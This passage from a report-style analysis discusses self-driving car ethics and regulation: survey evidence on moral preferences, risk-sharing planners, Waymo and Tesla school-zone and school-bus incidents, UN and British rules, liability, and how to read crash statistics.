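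Players only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, to about the same extent in every part of the world. They cared more about whether a pedestrian was crossing legally.

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. Players in the Eastern cluster favoured the young much less than the others did. Players in the Southern cluster favoured the young, women and the fit more strongly than the others did, but had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

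Some of these differences correlated with known differences between societies. Players in individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives, and those in countries with weak legal institutions were more tolerant of people crossing illegally. Players in countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, so much of the variation between countries has other causes.

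### Whether such answers should guide a car

One objection is that cars will hardly ever face these dilemmas. Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even improbable events will happen once millions of cars are on the road, and that the software needs some rule for them anyway. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how rare the dilemmas are, partly because drivers who die cannot report having faced one. These replies show that every car has a rule, even if it is only to brake hard and stay in its lane, but not that refining the rule deserves much effort. Engineers would probably save more people by making cars better at detecting pedestrians at night.

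The samples are also unrepresentative. Bonnefon and colleagues recruited people through a website for small online jobs and paid them 25 cents each, and the players of the Moral Machine chose to take part. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers should not treat their data as the last word, but point out that the answers fit established cultural patterns and that the players probably resemble the first users of driverless cars. Even if they do, a survey of likely passengers is a poor guide to the wishes of people outside the car, including all pedestrians.

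A more basic objection, which the researchers accept, is that a popular preference can still be wrong. They argue that governments should nevertheless know what the public thinks, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant, and because a government that gives children no priority will have to explain itself after a car has killed one. Those are good reasons to run the survey, but players who favour executives over homeless people reveal a prejudice that no carmaker should program into a car.

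In 2017, a German government commission issued what Awad and colleagues describe as the first official guidelines on whom self-driving cars should protect. They report that the rules put human life above animal life and forbid cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It also ruled that those "involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties". A car therefore may not swerve into people at a pavement café to save its passengers, who created the risk by travelling. The rule is less clear for a cyclist, who is also travelling but creates far less danger than a car.

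In the same year, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let people set their car's ethics. The settings might range from always protecting the passenger, through treating everyone alike, to putting others first. This would allow for the moral disagreements found in the surveys. But if people chose a setting the way they said they would choose a car, most would favour themselves, and pedestrians would be affected by a setting they had no part in choosing.

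### Planners that share out risk

Players of the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die, but a real car can only estimate this. Nearly all its choices involve small differences in risk, such as how much room to leave when overtaking. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that handles these everyday choices and the rare dilemmas the same way.

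The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would pose to every nearby road user. It rejects any path whose risk exceeds an acceptable maximum, unless no better one exists. It then scores the remaining paths, follows the one with the best score for a moment and repeats the process.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash data. It depends heavily on how much the collision would change a person's speed:

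Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here A is the person or vehicle in question, B is the other one, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle at which they collide. Suppose an 1,800 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 20 km/h. The cyclist and her bicycle together weigh 90 kg. Her speed changes by about 29 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. The planner also uses a separate harm model for people without a vehicle around them. It ignores their age and sex, as the German rules would require.

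The part of the cost that concerns risk combines four principles:

risk cost = w_B × (average risk − responsibility discount) + w_E × inequality + w_M × worst harm

Average risk favours the path that is safest for everyone taken together. Inequality is the average difference in risk between one road user and another, and it counts against a path that puts most of the danger on one person. Worst harm is the greatest injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Somebody has to choose each weight w.

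The responsibility discount reduces the weight of a road user who causes the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, though never to zero. Geisslinger and colleagues want it to discourage people from stepping in front of a car knowing it will stop. Motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because of their mass and speed. The researchers admit that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running for his life. A child chasing a ball poses a similar problem, since the discount would give her less protection even though she did not know about it.

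### Passing a cyclist

In a hypothetical case, a car with one occupant comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The car can pass close to her (path 1), pass further out and nearer to oncoming traffic (path 2), or wait 20 seconds for a wider stretch. The table gives each person's collision risk per million such encounters, assuming every collision would do the same harm.

| Option | Cyclist | Occupant | Total | Higher of the two | Delay |
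|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | None |
| Path 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | None |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 s |

If the car has to choose between the two passes, a rule that minimises total risk would select path 1, and a rule that minimises the risk to the worse-off person would select path 2. Neither rule is obviously mistaken. Path 1 leads to fewer collisions, but the cyclist bears five sixths of the risk so that someone else can overtake her.

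A planner that uses both average risk and inequality has to weigh them against each other. Average risk is 3 for path 1 and 3.5 for path 2, and the differences between the two people's risks are 4 and 1. With equal weights, the totals are 7 for path 1 and 4.5 for path 2, so the car takes path 2, which has the lower total. It would still take path 2 if inequality had a fifth of the weight of average risk, but it would take path 1 if inequality had a tenth. An engineer could therefore shift risk from one person to the other by changing the weights.

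Geisslinger and colleagues' own term for the worst-off would not settle the matter in the same way, because it depends only on how severe a crash would be, not on how likely it is. If a collision would be equally severe on both paths, the term is the same for both, even though the cyclist is more likely to be in a collision on path 1.

Waiting does at least as well as both passes on every measure except time. Compared with path 1, it cuts the cyclist's risk from 5 to 1. The occupant's risk stays at 1 and the occupant loses 20 seconds, so a car designed only to please its passengers would have no reason to wait.

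A self-driving car still has to give some weight to travel time, because otherwise no risk would be justified and it would stay parked. In a million encounters, waiting prevents four collisions and adds about 5,600 hours of delay, or 1,400 hours per collision. Etzioni and colleagues' respondents valued their travel time at €33 an hour, which makes the delay worth about €46,000 for each collision prevented. If all of these collisions caused serious injuries, most people would surely consider that cheap. If five more cars are stuck behind, each with one person in it, the figure rises to about €275,000, and it is less obvious that the car should wait.

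A maximum acceptable risk would exclude some of these choices from the weighing. With a limit of 4 per million for any one person, the car could not take path 1 while another option remained. With a limit of 2 per million, it would have to wait, no matter how much of a hurry its passenger was in.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, weighting its principles equally, and compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the risk to its own car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the risks to the car were similar with both planners, but the risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with the ethical planner. The researchers say the harm in the simulated crashes largely confirms this pattern, except that harm to road users outside the car was similar with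 both planners. They attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They did not test the responsibility discount, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have precise positions for both vehicles and calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there and may move into its path. The cyclist cannot tell whether the car behind has detected her.

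They built a planner that also estimates how well others can predict the car's movements, and tested it on 683 scenarios. Compared with a car that considered only its own risk, one that balanced its own risk with that of other road users took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the combined risk was never higher than when the car considered only itself. A third version, which considered only the other road users, did worst overall because it put its own occupants in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the balanced version did.

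Considering other people did not always slow the car down. It merged into a narrow gap between two vehicles when the researchers assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider gap when they assumed that drivers could not. The researchers had to choose these levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of what others expect from a self-driving car are still at an early stage. The other road users again did not react. The results show that a planner can shift risk towards its own car, but they do not yet show how much safer a real cyclist would be.

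### School zones and school buses

Conflicts between a passenger's time and other people's safety are easiest to see near schools. Several American cases are at different stages, and it would be a mistake to treat them all as proven:

| Case | Evidence | Official position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones | A petition, with three videos | NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate |
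| Waymo cars passing stopped school buses before a software update | Videos, and Waymo's own recall report | Waymo recalled the cars in December 2025 |
| Waymo cars passing school buses after the update | Cameras on buses, and incidents that NHTSA has counted | NHTSA is examining whether the update worked |

NHTSA's file on the Tesla petition lists four incidents. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or reject the petition, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). Granting it would only start an investigation. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) stresses that the review does not imply that Tesla has broken any rule.

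If the allegation is true, the passengers gained very little. Suppose a car drives at 48 km/h through a 300-metre school zone with a limit of 32 km/h (20 mph). The passenger saves 11 seconds compared with driving at the limit. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead and the car starts braking at 8 m/s² after half a second, a car travelling at 32 km/h stops just short of her, but one travelling at 48 km/h hits her at about 40 km/h.

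On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). This comparison covers how fast the car reacted, but not whether 17 mph was slow enough on a street with other children nearby. NHTSA said it would look at how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off times.

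American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel drove round a stopped bus in Atlanta. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that, in certain circumstances, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus's signals were off.

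The recall report also mentions features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles. Their place in the report suggests that they contributed to the fault. If they did, a rule meant to help one group of people endangered another. The car has to move for an ambulance, such as the one stuck behind a Waymo in San Francisco, but stay where it is for a school bus.

Waymo says it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. Incidents continued, and one on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), NTSB investigators found that the car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin, Texas. It then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No choice of weights would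 have prevented this, because the planner had received a false answer.

Five other vehicles passed that bus. Waymo argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's cars committed at least two dozen in about five months. If human drivers committed about 5,000 in that time, Waymo accounted for about 0.5% of the total. Its cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and the company's statement doesn't include that percentage.

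NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo's software update, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The update did not end the problem, but it may still have helped, since the cars may have met many more buses after it than before. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because police can only cite incidents they learn about.

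The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. In a November 2025 letter quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), the district's lawyer wrote that one car had driven past a bus while a student was in the road. Waymo refused the request. A pause would have inconvenienced its passengers for a few hours a day, but refusing it left students at risk.

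### Who should set the weights

A passenger has the best claim to decide about risks to herself. She knows whether she is late for a film or on her way to a dying relative, and people already make such decisions whenever they drive. A setting could also let her be more considerate than the law requires. But in the cyclist's case, the occupant's risk was the same whether the car took path 1 or waited, so she would only be deciding how much to endanger someone else to save herself time. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks such an algorithm is to blame for the harm it does. If she is, being able to choose the setting benefits her less than it seems to.

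The maker knows most about what its cars can detect and how reliable the risk estimates are. It can correct a bad choice across a whole fleet within weeks, and a robotaxi company that needs a city's goodwill has a reason to treat people outside its cars well. But the maker's income comes from the people inside. The Swedish business paper Dagens PS, in *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, reports that Tesla, which is seeking EU approval for its driver assistance, has promised not to let its cars exceed speed limits by more than 10%. That would still allow 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, a margin that Tesla chose and that people walking there might not have allowed.

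A legislature can bind every company at once, so that none loses customers by being more considerate than its rivals. Cyclists and pedestrians can vote for it, though children cannot. Legislatures already make similar decisions when they set speed limits, which involve deciding how much danger to accept to save time. The surveys suggest that people would resent a law requiring their car to sacrifice them, but a minimum distance for overtaking cyclists would be a much smaller imposition and might be no more controversial than a speed limit. Lawmakers do not need to specify how to weigh people's safety in every manoeuvre. School bus laws, for example, simply require the car to wait, even if no child is in sight.

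The public could also decide more directly, through surveys or a panel of local people. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a "social consensus agreed upon by all road users" and plan studies of what people prefer. This gives those who bear the risk a say, and they may be more willing to accept a rule they helped to make. But most adults in many places drive far more than they cycle, and a majority could vote for shorter journeys that put cyclists at greater risk. The German commission's ban on ranking people by age protects minorities in a way that a poll would not.

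It seems best for the legislature to set the limits that nobody may trade away, such as speed limits, stopping for school buses and a maximum risk to any one person outside the car. Within those limits, a public process could decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, and the carmaker would apply that decision and publish the weights it uses. The passenger could then choose among the remaining options, and software that learns her preferences belongs at this stage. Whether the resulting behaviour is good enough for the road is a separate legal question, which regulators often answer by comparing the car with a competent driver.

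Publishing the weights will not be enough for cars that learn to drive from examples, because their software may contain no number that stands for a cyclist's safety. A regulator could still test each company's car by having a cyclist, or a dummy on a moving platform, travel ahead of it on the same narrow road a few hundred times. The regulator would record how long the car waits and how much room it leaves when it passes.

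## Approving a system and settling who answers for a crash

Somebody has to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough before it goes on sale, and find out who was driving and who should pay if it crashes. The two decisions are connected, because if an authority lets the person in the car stop watching the road, it is harder to justify blaming her for missing a hazard.

### How responsibility moves with control

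A crash can lead to a prosecution, a claim for compensation, or a claim that the car was defective, and each has its own rules. SAE's levels do not decide any of them, because they are engineering definitions and the law differs between countries. But where legislators have dealt with automated driving, responsibility has tended to move roughly like this:

| System in use | Who answers for the driving | What the person must still do |
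|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The driver, though the maker may be liable for a defective design | Watch the road and correct the car |
| Level 3 | Mainly the maker, while the system is on | Take over on request or after an evident failure |
| Level 4, no driver | The company that makes or runs the car | Nothing to do with driving |

UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions concerning the approval* (2024) leaves responsibility with the driver at Level 2. If the commuter's Level 2 car hits a stationary lorry, the police will therefore investigate her first. If her Level 3 car hits one while she is reading her mail, she has done nothing wrong. If she ignored a takeover request before the crash, she shares the blame, although the car should still have stopped safely.

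In Germany, a car's registered keeper is liable for most injuries it causes, even if nobody drove badly. The keeper's insurer pays the compensation and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was at fault, whereas an American victim usually has to prove negligence or a defect.

### People who had no real chance to act

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

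One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but automation had left the pilots little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in the middle of an emergency.

The Uber crash in Tempe fits the idea less well. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. She deserved some blame for looking at her phone, but the lack of any charge against the company, which had supervised her poorly, is harder to defend.

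If a car travelling at 100 km/h hands back control one second before a collision, the driver has 28 metres left in which to react. One second is well under half the average takeover time in the experiments Zhang and colleagues collected. The log will correctly show that the driver was in control at impact, but a law that blamed her for that reason would reward the maker for handing over late.

It would be fairer to ask whether she was warned or could see the danger, whether she had time to respond, and whether the car let her. Courts could apply the same test to remote staff. The employee in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, but how much blame that person deserves depends on how clear the picture was and how long they had to answer.

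### The first global rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the same requirements for automated driving systems under two international agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. The requirements do not cover driver assistance. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report carried by CTV News. Under this agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement, under which countries do not recognise each other's approvals.

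The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185, and its counterpart is Global Technical Regulation 26. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

Safety management is how a company finds and deals with danger from a system's design to its withdrawal. Manufacturers must have it audited. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, or what happens after a test driver reports a near miss. An audit could find failings that track tests can't, such as Uber's neglect of its operators' complacency.

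Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Suppose a maker claims that its car will not hit a stationary vehicle on a dark motorway at 110 km/h. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 93 metres to stop. The maker then needs strong evidence that the sensors recognise a stationary vehicle from further away than that, that the brakes can slow the car at that rate, and that the car slows down when rain shortens the sensors' range.

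The evidence for approval must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, because each has different weaknesses. A simulator can run a million versions of a cut-in overnight, but its results are unreliable if the simulated tyres grip better than real ones. The rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible, for instance by comparing simulated braking with braking on a track. Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its performance, because earlier testing can miss problems. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, came to light only after its cars were carrying passengers.

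This approach can accommodate designs that nobody had thought of when the rules were written, but it requires an authority to judge a long argument by a company that wants approval. Not every country will have the staff to do that. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that only accept another country's approval, the United Kingdom replied that they apply only to those granting it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). A lenient or overstretched authority could therefore approve a weak safety case for dozens of countries at once.

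### As safe as a competent driver

Under the UN rules, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

The comparison with a competent driver is also rather vague. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats it as a general comparison and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it in each country. They may use several methods, which the guidance does not rank.

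One way to judge a self-driving car is to simulate an attentive driver in the situation that led to a crash and see whether she would have avoided it. Another is to compare the car's crash rate with that of human drivers. A car can do well on one test and badly on the other. It might brake faster than any person but approach schools so quickly that it still hits more children than human drivers do. Another car might have an excellent overall record but drive past stopped school buses. An authority should probably require both comparisons.

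The experts also disagreed about who counts as another road user. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, proposed including animals in the definition. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question, noting that the rules already list animal behaviour among the things a car may have to handle.

### What the UN rules require at a handover

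*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a person to take over on request from those that do not. The commuter's Level 3 feature is the first kind. Before her car hands over control, it has to verify that she is ready, which should prevent her from thinking the car is still driving when it is not. If she is missing or does not respond, the car has to bring itself to a safe state.

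Under the rules, one sign of attention is a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. Experts amended this wording in May 2026. Gaze alone does not prove that a driver is ready, so makers would do better to combine it with other evidence, such as steady steering in the first moments of the handover.

The forum also adopted about 90 amendments to existing rules so that they still make sense for automated cars, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

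### When the rules take effect

Press reports disagree about when Regulation 185 takes effect. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026), a republished UN News story, said it was expected in about a month, while AFP quoted an official who expected it in January 2027.

January is right, provided few parties object. In a formal notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, about 30 January 2027. With 62 parties, 13 objections would stop it. The notice went out about five weeks after the vote, which may explain the one-month figure.

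Under the 1998 version, by contrast, a successful vote formally establishes the global regulation, but each country must then begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why. The American vote in June therefore did not change American law.

China has already put much of this into national rules. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, will apply to new models from 1 July 2027 and to all models a year later. Under the standard, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes during its minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over, which should reduce the danger of stopping in a fast lane.

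### The British user-in-charge

The UN rules deal with the vehicle and leave liability to each country. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers both. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act also requires safety principles intended to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives.

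A person who could take control but is not driving is the "user-in-charge". While an authorised feature is on, she is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light or speeds, the authorities deal with the company instead. She still has duties unrelated to steering, such as having insurance, and must remain fit to drive.

The driver's immunity can end after a takeover request. The car must give her time to respond, and if she doesn't respond within that time, she becomes responsible for the driving again. Even then, the car must cope safely with her failure to respond. This removes most of the maker's advantage from a last-second handover, because switching the system off is not enough to shift responsibility to her.

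Responsibility for a crash is less clear in the first seconds after a driver takes over. Once she is steering, she is a driver like any other, but she may not yet have taken in the traffic around her. Courts will presumably have to decide how much allowance to make for that.

For a car that needs nobody to take over, a licensed operator deals with problems such as breakdowns. Under a 2018 act, injured people can claim from the car's insurer, which can then claim against the company. The 2024 act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could lead people to think it drives itself. The immunity does not cover Level 2 systems, so a British owner who sleeps at the wheel of a Tesla that needs supervision would commit an offence.

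The act needs many detailed regulations before it can work fully. As of 2025, the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

### The American position

The United States has no comparable national protection. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without NHTSA's approval, though the agency can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. Many of those standards assume a human driver, so NHTSA has examined 81 of them to see how they could apply to unconventional automated vehicles.

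The states decide most questions of traffic law and liability, and their rules differ. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the operator under its traffic laws. Until July 2026, California police had nobody to ticket when a car with no one in it broke a traffic rule. Since then, they have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car commits a violation.

A driver in the United States who reads her mail in a Level 3 car has to know the law of the state she is in, and perhaps that of the next state on her route. A company can promise to pay for crashes that happen while its system is on, but a prosecutor can still charge the driver.

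### Finding out who was driving

All these rules depend on establishing who or what was in control. In July 2026 the NTSB confirmed that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal Tesla crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). NHTSA was also investigating the crash.

Investigators start with the car's event data recorder, which stores speed, pedal positions and similar readings from the last few seconds before a crash. American recorders have typically kept five seconds, and NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 to extend this to 20. The recorder may not show whether an assistance system was on, so investigators also need the maker's logs. They compare this data with camera footage, phone records, skid marks and witness accounts.

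The order of events matters more than any single reading. An invented log might look like this:

| Seconds before impact | Entry |
|---|---|
| 9 | Car warns the driver to watch the road |
| 4 | Driver presses the accelerator, and the car keeps steering but no longer controls its speed |
| 1 | Driver brakes, and the system switches off |
| 0 | Impact |

The driver overrode the system, and it was off at impact. The crash would still count as one involving driver assistance under NHTSA's reporting order, which covers systems that were on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A newspaper could base its headline on any of these facts.

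The NTSB's finding in July shows who was in control, but it does not by itself show why the driver overrode the system. A driver may press the accelerator to go faster, by mistaking it for the brake, or because the car has slowed down for no visible reason. In the last case, the car contributed to the crash even though the driver was controlling the speed.

The new UN rules should make such disputes easier to resolve. They require automated cars to record safety-relevant data, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a correction that makes images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The rules exclude driver assistance, so they would not apply to the car in the invented case. Even if they did, the images would show what was on the road when the driver pressed the accelerator, but not what she was looking at when the car warned her nine seconds before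 impact.

Access to crash data is also a problem. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in the United States in which a Tesla system was reported as on, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. A report that the system was on does not show that it caused the crash. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue its crash reporting with lighter requirements, which it said would focus the reporting more on safety-critical information. The change would help if it removed trivial entries, but not if it removed the details outsiders need to tell a software failure from a crash in which someone else hit the car.

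### How a jury divided the blame

The best-known American verdict on driver assistance concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

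McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored them poorly and had led them to expect too much of it. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

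On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, nearly three quarters of the total award. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they are not divided by share of responsibility.

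In this case, Tesla said it could not find some of the car's records, but an expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered them from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything on purpose. Few injured people could afford such an expert, which is a good reason to give investigators and victims a right to such records.

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may still change.

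The verdict shows that a carmaker can be held liable even when the driver overrode the system, and that a jury may blame a company for what its customers came to believe about a car. But it does not bind other juries. In 2023, a California jury cleared Tesla in another case, over a fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot.

### How to read a safety record

A court looks at one crash, while an approval authority needs to know how many crashes happen over a given distance.

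That rate can mislead if the roads differ. In this invented example, assistance makes no difference at all to the risk on either kind of road:

| | Motorway, 1 crash per million km | City, 4 crashes per million km | Overall rate per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| With assistance | 9 million km, 9 crashes | 1 million km, 4 crashes | 1.3 |
| Without assistance | 3 million km, 3 crashes | 7 million km, 28 crashes | 3.1 |

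The assisted cars appear to have 58% fewer crashes only because people use assistance mostly on motorways.

The two sides of a comparison also have to count the same events. A robotaxi company may record every scratch, while human drivers don't report many of theirs. NHTSA has estimated that about 60% of American crashes that only damage property, and 32% of those that injure somebody, are not reported to the police. Comparing every contact involving a robotaxi with police-reported human crashes is therefore biased against robotaxis, and comparing only their airbag crashes with all police-reported human ones has the opposite bias. Crashes that set off an airbag or seriously injure somebody are better for comparison because they rarely go unreported, but there are fewer of them.

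Small numbers limit what anyone can conclude about deaths. American roads see roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is:

P(0) = e^(−rm)

This falls below 5% when rm reaches about 3. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 230 million miles without a death before one could be reasonably sure its death rate was below the national rate. If it had one death, it would need to drive further.

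### Waymo without a driver

In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared crashes involving the company's cars with those involving human drivers in the same areas. The cars drove 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers excluded motorways for both groups and counted crashes no matter who caused them.

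Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes were rare. The cars also had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, with a much narrower interval of 87% to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

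This is strong evidence that the cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. It would be stronger if independent researchers with full access to the data had reached the same result, but Waymo publishes enough for outsiders to check much of the calculation.

The study compares the cars with actual drivers, though, rather than with the competent and careful driver used as the standard in UN and British rules. Drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30% of American road deaths, and a benchmark that excluded them would be harder to beat. The study also cannot show how safe the cars are on motorways, where Waymo suspended paid rides in November 2026, or in cities it entered later. Its 56.7 million miles are about a quarter of the distance needed to say much about deaths.

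### Tesla with a driver

In late 2025 Tesla began publishing figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It claimed that North American drivers using the system travelled about 5.1 million miles per major collision, about seven times the average American driver's figure of about 699,000 miles. Tesla counts a collision if the system was on within five seconds of it, which rightly includes many cases where the driver took over at the last moment.

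The comparison with the national average is still weak, because the average includes older cars, harder roads and drivers who could not afford a new Tesla.

A larger problem is that the figure measures the car and its driver together. When a driver brakes because the car has failed to detect a pedestrian, Tesla's record shows no collision. If drivers prevented nine out of ten collisions the system would have caused, the system alone would have a collision about every 510,000 miles, which is worse than the national average Tesla used. Nobody outside the company knows whether the proportion is nine in ten or one in ten. The record may help an owner decide whether to use the system under supervision, as intended, but it cannot show that the car is safe without supervision.

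Waymo's record does not have this problem, because nobody inside could correct the car's driving. Waymo's remote staff advise the cars but do not normally brake for them. The two companies' headline figures therefore measure different things, and ranking one above the other makes little sense.

US senators raised questions about Tesla's safety claims in 2026. Tesla's answers would be most informative if they gave the miles driven with its driver-assistance system on for each type of road, how often drivers intervened to prevent a collision, and the crashes that happened soon after the system switched off. For its driverless cars, the most informative answer would list miles with nobody on board to intervene separately from miles with an employee in the car.

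### The European approval and its sealed file

European authorities had to approve Tesla's supervised system before customers could use it. UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 assistance but did not allow everything the system does. Tesla therefore also sought exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which is meant for technology that existing rules did not foresee.

Under that article, one country's authority can grant a provisional approval if the maker shows that the new technology is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is at first valid only in that country, though other countries may accept it. The European Commission, after a vote by the member states, decides whether it becomes valid throughout the EU. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, tested the system and approved it in 2026.

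The approval leaves the system at Level 2, with the driver responsible.

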